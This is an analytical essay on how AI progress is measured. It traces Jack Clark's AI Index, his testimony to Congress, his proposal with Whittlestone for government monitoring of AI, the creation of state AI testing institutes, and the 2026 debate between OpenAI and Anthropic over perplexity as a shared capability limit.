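### How tests wear out

By March 2021, AI systems were solving benchmarks so quickly that Clark greeted an unsolved one, MATH, with "trepidation and relief". MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from American high school mathematics competitions. In one of them, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, made up of six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows. Models based on GPT-2 scored 6.9% at best. The larger GPT-3 models did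 better on some kinds of problem and worse on others. Clark thought it was good news that the field was "a long, long way from solving it".

It turned out to be about three and a half years away. Google's Minerva model solved 50.3% of the MATH problems in June 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had solved 94.8% of a sample of 500, and said that leading models now scored too well on MATH for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them. Clark had also written that "just scaling things up" did not help in this area, which was at least partly right. Minerva's developers gave a very large model extra training on mathematical text, and OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering.

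Models have not taken much longer to score highly on harder tests. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take specialists hours or days, and the models of the time solved less than 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25%. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026).

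A test that is useful for such a short time is arguably a poor basis for a long-term record. One answer is to replace it, as researchers did with GLUE and SQuAD, and to treat how long each test lasts as evidence of progress. This is only a rough guide, because a new test may last longer just because its questions are harder. For two kinds of logical reasoning, the 2021 AI Index instead used measures that let the set of problems change over time and divide credit for progress among individual systems.

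Replacing a benchmark also takes time, and an annual report is already slow. The 2021 editors described three new sets of images meant to expose weaknesses that ImageNet missed, including one of drawings and other artwork and one of photographs degraded by effects such as fog and blur. They planned to wait a couple of years for enough results to draw a graph, whereas AI systems had outperformed people on SQuAD 2.0 ten months after its release.

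## The case that public measurement helps governments

In *Import AI* 240, the March 2021 issue in which he announced the fourth AI Index report, Clark argued for measuring AI because the companies that build it know more about it than governments and the public do. He thought that better tracking of AI progress would reduce some of these "information asymmetries". The Index was a prototype for such tracking, and he hoped that within a few years governments would pay for their own assessments of technology and use the Index as "one bit of evidence". He also expected the transparency to help AI researchers and companies develop better norms.

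These claims are modest, and some could be true without the others. A government might learn a lot from its own tests even if no company changed its behaviour. An annual report might also do little to close the gap, even if the gap is real.

### The testimony of 2018

Clark had made much of this case to Congress three years earlier, when he appeared before a House subcommittee on information technology as OpenAI's strategy and communications director. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) listed four kinds of information he had found missing while working on the Index. Self-driving car makers kept their performance figures secret. Robotics researchers had no standard test environments. Little was known about where governments and companies were using AI, or whether it was ready for fields such as healthcare.

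Only the self-driving example is clearly an information asymmetry. In the other cases, including jobs, probably nobody had complete information, not even companies. Clark quoted the World Economic Forum's forecast that by 2020 AI would destroy about 7 million jobs and create 2 million, and one from the research firm Gartner of 1.8 million destroyed and 2.3 million created. The two forecasts differ even on whether the total number of jobs would rise or fall. Clark was right that the government should measure AI's effect on jobs, but the reason is that companies didn't know it either, and the remedy is surveys and research.

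When companies keep data secret, governments need a different remedy, such as making disclosure a condition of a permit. California already required companies with permits to test self-driving cars on its roads to report each year how often the human driver had to take over. These figures are hard to compare because companies drive on different roads, but the permit condition meant that the state got them.

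Clark wanted Congress to fund long-term measurement and perhaps make one agency the "pre-eminent measurer of AI". He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also asked for more public competitions and raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. His main argument was that officials who measure a technology learn to understand it. He told the subcommittee that, however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the best way to get a correct view of a subject is to learn about it yourself.

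According to FedScoop, lawmakers and witnesses agreed that the government needed metrics for what AI could do. The same article mistakenly called OpenAI a think tank, which gives some support to Clark's point about how little people in Washington knew.

### What governments would measure

Clark developed the idea into a full proposal with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their 2021 paper, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time so that officials notice changes.

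Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to start with AI systems already in use. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. NIST tested more than a hundred systems the next year and also found large demographic differences. But companies keep updating their products, so an audit soon goes out of date. Whittlestone and Clark therefore proposed that governments test commercial systems continuously against existing datasets. Governments could then publish rankings, which would inform buyers and give companies a reason to compete on fairness.

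Governments would also track research by combining the kinds of data that the Index collected separately. If researchers publish many papers in a field but scores on its benchmarks barely move, the field may be stuck and need a different kind of funding. If scores rise quickly and few people work on the subject, more money may produce a lot of progress. Officials could also compare progress on ImageNet with progress on its harder variants to see whether the reliability of image-recognition systems was improving as fast as their accuracy.

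Whittlestone and Clark cited research on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. A government that knew who was using the most computing power could therefore guess who would build the most capable systems, before those systems reached the market.

Whittlestone and Clark expected that a government might set up a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions, so they sensibly recommended small pilot projects, each tied to a definite policy need. One pilot would record cases of harm caused by AI, and another would track which industries were adopting it. A close connection to decision-makers doesn't guarantee that a body will survive, though. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment even though the office worked directly for it.

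A bigger problem is that, according to a footnote in Whittlestone and Clark's paper, governments would not seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could expect to get. They allow elsewhere for some confidential sharing about security threats, but a customer cannot see an unreleased model or the results of a company's internal tests, which is where the information asymmetry is greatest.

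Their proposal is better suited to public information that governments fail to use. They write that the technologies then affecting society had been in research and development for well over a decade, and that governments could have followed the progress of image recognition and synthetic media long before companies deployed them widely.

### What the experts could not measure

The Index's workshop of October 2019 was partly an attempt to find out what a better system of measurement would need. The participants gave more than 40 presentations. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, drew six problems from them:

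- how to define AI
- how to measure technical progress and what contributes to it
- how to use and improve data on publications
- how to measure the effect of AI on the economy, especially on jobs
- how to measure its effect on society, including human rights and sustainable development
- how to measure the risks of AI systems in use

Researchers already had hundreds of benchmarks for technical progress, so it looks like the easiest of these to measure, but a "human-level" score can mean little. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave the workshop an example in which a system has to complete a sentence with another name for "Father Chrostmas". A person sees past the misspelling and answers "Santa Claus", but the systems of the time were quite likely to get it wrong. A government office that handles letters from the public would receive misspellings every day, so a high score on clean text would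 be little help in deciding whether to buy the software.

Measuring AI's role in the economy is harder because there is no test for it. Surveys of which companies use AI are slow and expensive, so some researchers at the workshop used job adverts instead, or counted how often executives mentioned AI when discussing their results with investors. Evan Schnidman reported that the financial industry had by far the most mentions. But an executive can talk about AI that the company hardly uses. Erik Brynjolfsson told the workshop that even heavy spending on AI may not show up in productivity for years, because companies have to reorganise their work first.

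Another speaker, Rachel Thomas, said that metrics tend to capture what is easy to measure instead of real impact. The 2021 AI Index supports this. One of its nine main findings was that AI ethics lacks benchmarks for relating public debate about the technology to its development. The editors instead counted conference papers with ethics-related words in their titles and identified the ethics stories that got the most news coverage. A government can use these counts to gauge interest in the subject, but not to judge whether a particular system treats people fairly.

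Clark wrote in the newsletter that most checks for bias were one-off studies and that there were few standard tests. He also doubted how far anyone could standardise a test for something as complex as bias, so the shortage of such tests seems less likely to be an oversight that another year's work could fix.

Data on diversity were also limited. Among new AI PhDs in 2019 who were US residents, 45% were white, 22.4% Asian, 3.2% Hispanic and 2.4% African American. The remaining 27% either belonged to other groups or had no recorded ethnicity. Much of the report's diversity data came from universities, although about two thirds of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry that year. Officials could learn very little from the report about who was building image recognition in companies, even though they could learn a good deal about the technology itself.

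### Whether anyone acted on the numbers

Measurement helps governments only if officials act on it. The 2021 AI Index reported that mentions of AI in the congressional record had more than tripled from one two-year Congress to the next. This is good evidence that Congress was paying more attention to AI, but it does little to show that the Index was the reason. Competition with China and news about facial recognition could have had the same effect, and a member can mention AI without knowing any data about it.

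At least one of the Index's figures reached Congress. In his 2018 testimony, Clark reported that the number of American jobs on Indeed requiring AI skills was 4.5 times as high as in 2013, and he used this to argue for more funded PhD places. But Clark brought the figure himself, so his testimony is weak evidence that the Index helped the government, as are his regular visits to Washington. Both put data in front of officials, but neither shows that anyone decided differently as a result.

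A law that Congress passed in January 2021 is more relevant. It required NIST to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI, which is close to what Clark had asked for. But he had acknowledged in 2018 that NIST was already working on AI standards and metrics, so the agency might well have got the job even if he hadn't asked.

There is better evidence that measurement can change companies' behaviour, at least when it names them. IBM changed its facial recognition system after Gender Shades, though no law required it to. Clark had cited such cases in his testimony to argue that exposing bias leads companies to fix it. But general awareness seems to have had less effect. In a McKinsey survey quoted in the 2021 Index, fewer companies than the year before considered personal privacy a relevant risk of AI, and the share taking steps to reduce it had not changed. The Index mostly published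 trends for the whole field, which put little pressure on any one company.

### Measuring an industry from inside it

Clark had a conflict of interest, since he helped choose public measures of AI while working for companies that developed it. OpenAI and Anthropic could gain from measures that made AI look important or favoured the kind of system they built. The footnote that ruled out privileged access was also convenient for Anthropic, Clark's employer by then, though he and Whittlestone may simply have thought that governments would never get it.

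They predicted that if governments did not act, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. That warning applies rather well to the Index. Mishra and colleagues list its sponsors as McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, PricewaterhouseCoopers and AI21 Labs, which Shoham co-founded.

There are some good replies. Mishra and colleagues disclosed the sponsors on the first page of their paper, and Clark told his readers about his role in the Index. He was also only one of eleven people on the 2021 steering committee, six of whom had posts at Stanford. This is somewhat less reassuring in hindsight, because two of the six, Deep Ganguli and Michael Sellitto, later joined Anthropic. The Index also published its raw data, so outsiders could check its calculations, though they couldn't tell from the data what the committee had left out.

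The best reply is that Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments set the aims of measurement and keep control of the main datasets, because otherwise companies might "mark their own work". If governments had followed this advice, people in Clark's position would have had less influence. Published criticism of his double role seems scarce, perhaps because the Index had no power over anyone. He remained co-director of the Index through the 2024 report. By the next edition, Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California held the post alongside Raymond Perrault.

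### Governments that now test models

Several governments have since built the capacity that Clark asked for. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The United States put its own institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, inside NIST, the agency Clark had suggested five years earlier. Japan and Singapore have similar bodies. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before release, and the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

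The European Union has gone further and made cooperation compulsory. When its AI Act was still a proposal, Whittlestone and Clark mentioned it as a law that would need good measurement to work. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

Clark's hope that governments would invest in assessing AI therefore came true within three years. The Index probably contributed only a little to this, since most of it happened after ChatGPT had made AI a concern for heads of government. The new institutes also went beyond the limit in the 2021 footnote, because they could test models before release, which ordinary customers cannot do.

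Anthropic now argues for more openness than that footnote called for. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI companies. It proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. Customers cannot observe any of these. Anthropic published its own figures and plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. This would narrow the gap between what AI companies and outsiders know far more than another count of papers would, although Anthropic still chose the measures.

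### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure for all the leading companies to share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that they should use perplexity to compare their models and inform common safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads, it gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, called a token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

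loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has only two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Lower scores are better on both measures. Two companies can compare their scores only if they use the same text and divide it into tokens the same way, because both choices affect the result.

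Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

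Perplexity has an advantage over most of the benchmarks in the Index because models have kept improving on it for years, while many tests have become too easy to be useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that lower loss has come with better reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

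In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to using loss as a limit. He called it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, companies train their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for doing tasks well, and pretraining loss does not reflect this stage at all. A limit based on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 alike. Lorica writes that the two models had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

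According to Lorica, Kaplan's article also describes two ways a limit on pretraining could backfire. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Companies might also game the limit by leaving out training text that resembled the test, so that their models looked worse at prediction than they really were. These are strong objections to relying on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements and raising each limit only when companies were better able to understand and monitor their models.

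Kaplan was the lead author of one of the scaling-law papers that Whittlestone and Clark cited in 2021 as a sign that progress in AI was partly predictable. His position is less of a reversal than it may seem, because a measure can be good for forecasting and still make a poor limit. Companies have little reason to distort a measure that is used only for forecasting.

The exchange also somewhat supports Clark's idea that transparency improves norms. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they would help its competitors, and twelve days later Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. But outsiders would find it hard to check either set, because companies measure pretraining loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, and the leading companies rarely let anyone else use that model. A government that wanted to enforce a limit would have to trust the companies' figures or demand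 the kind of privileged access that Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out.
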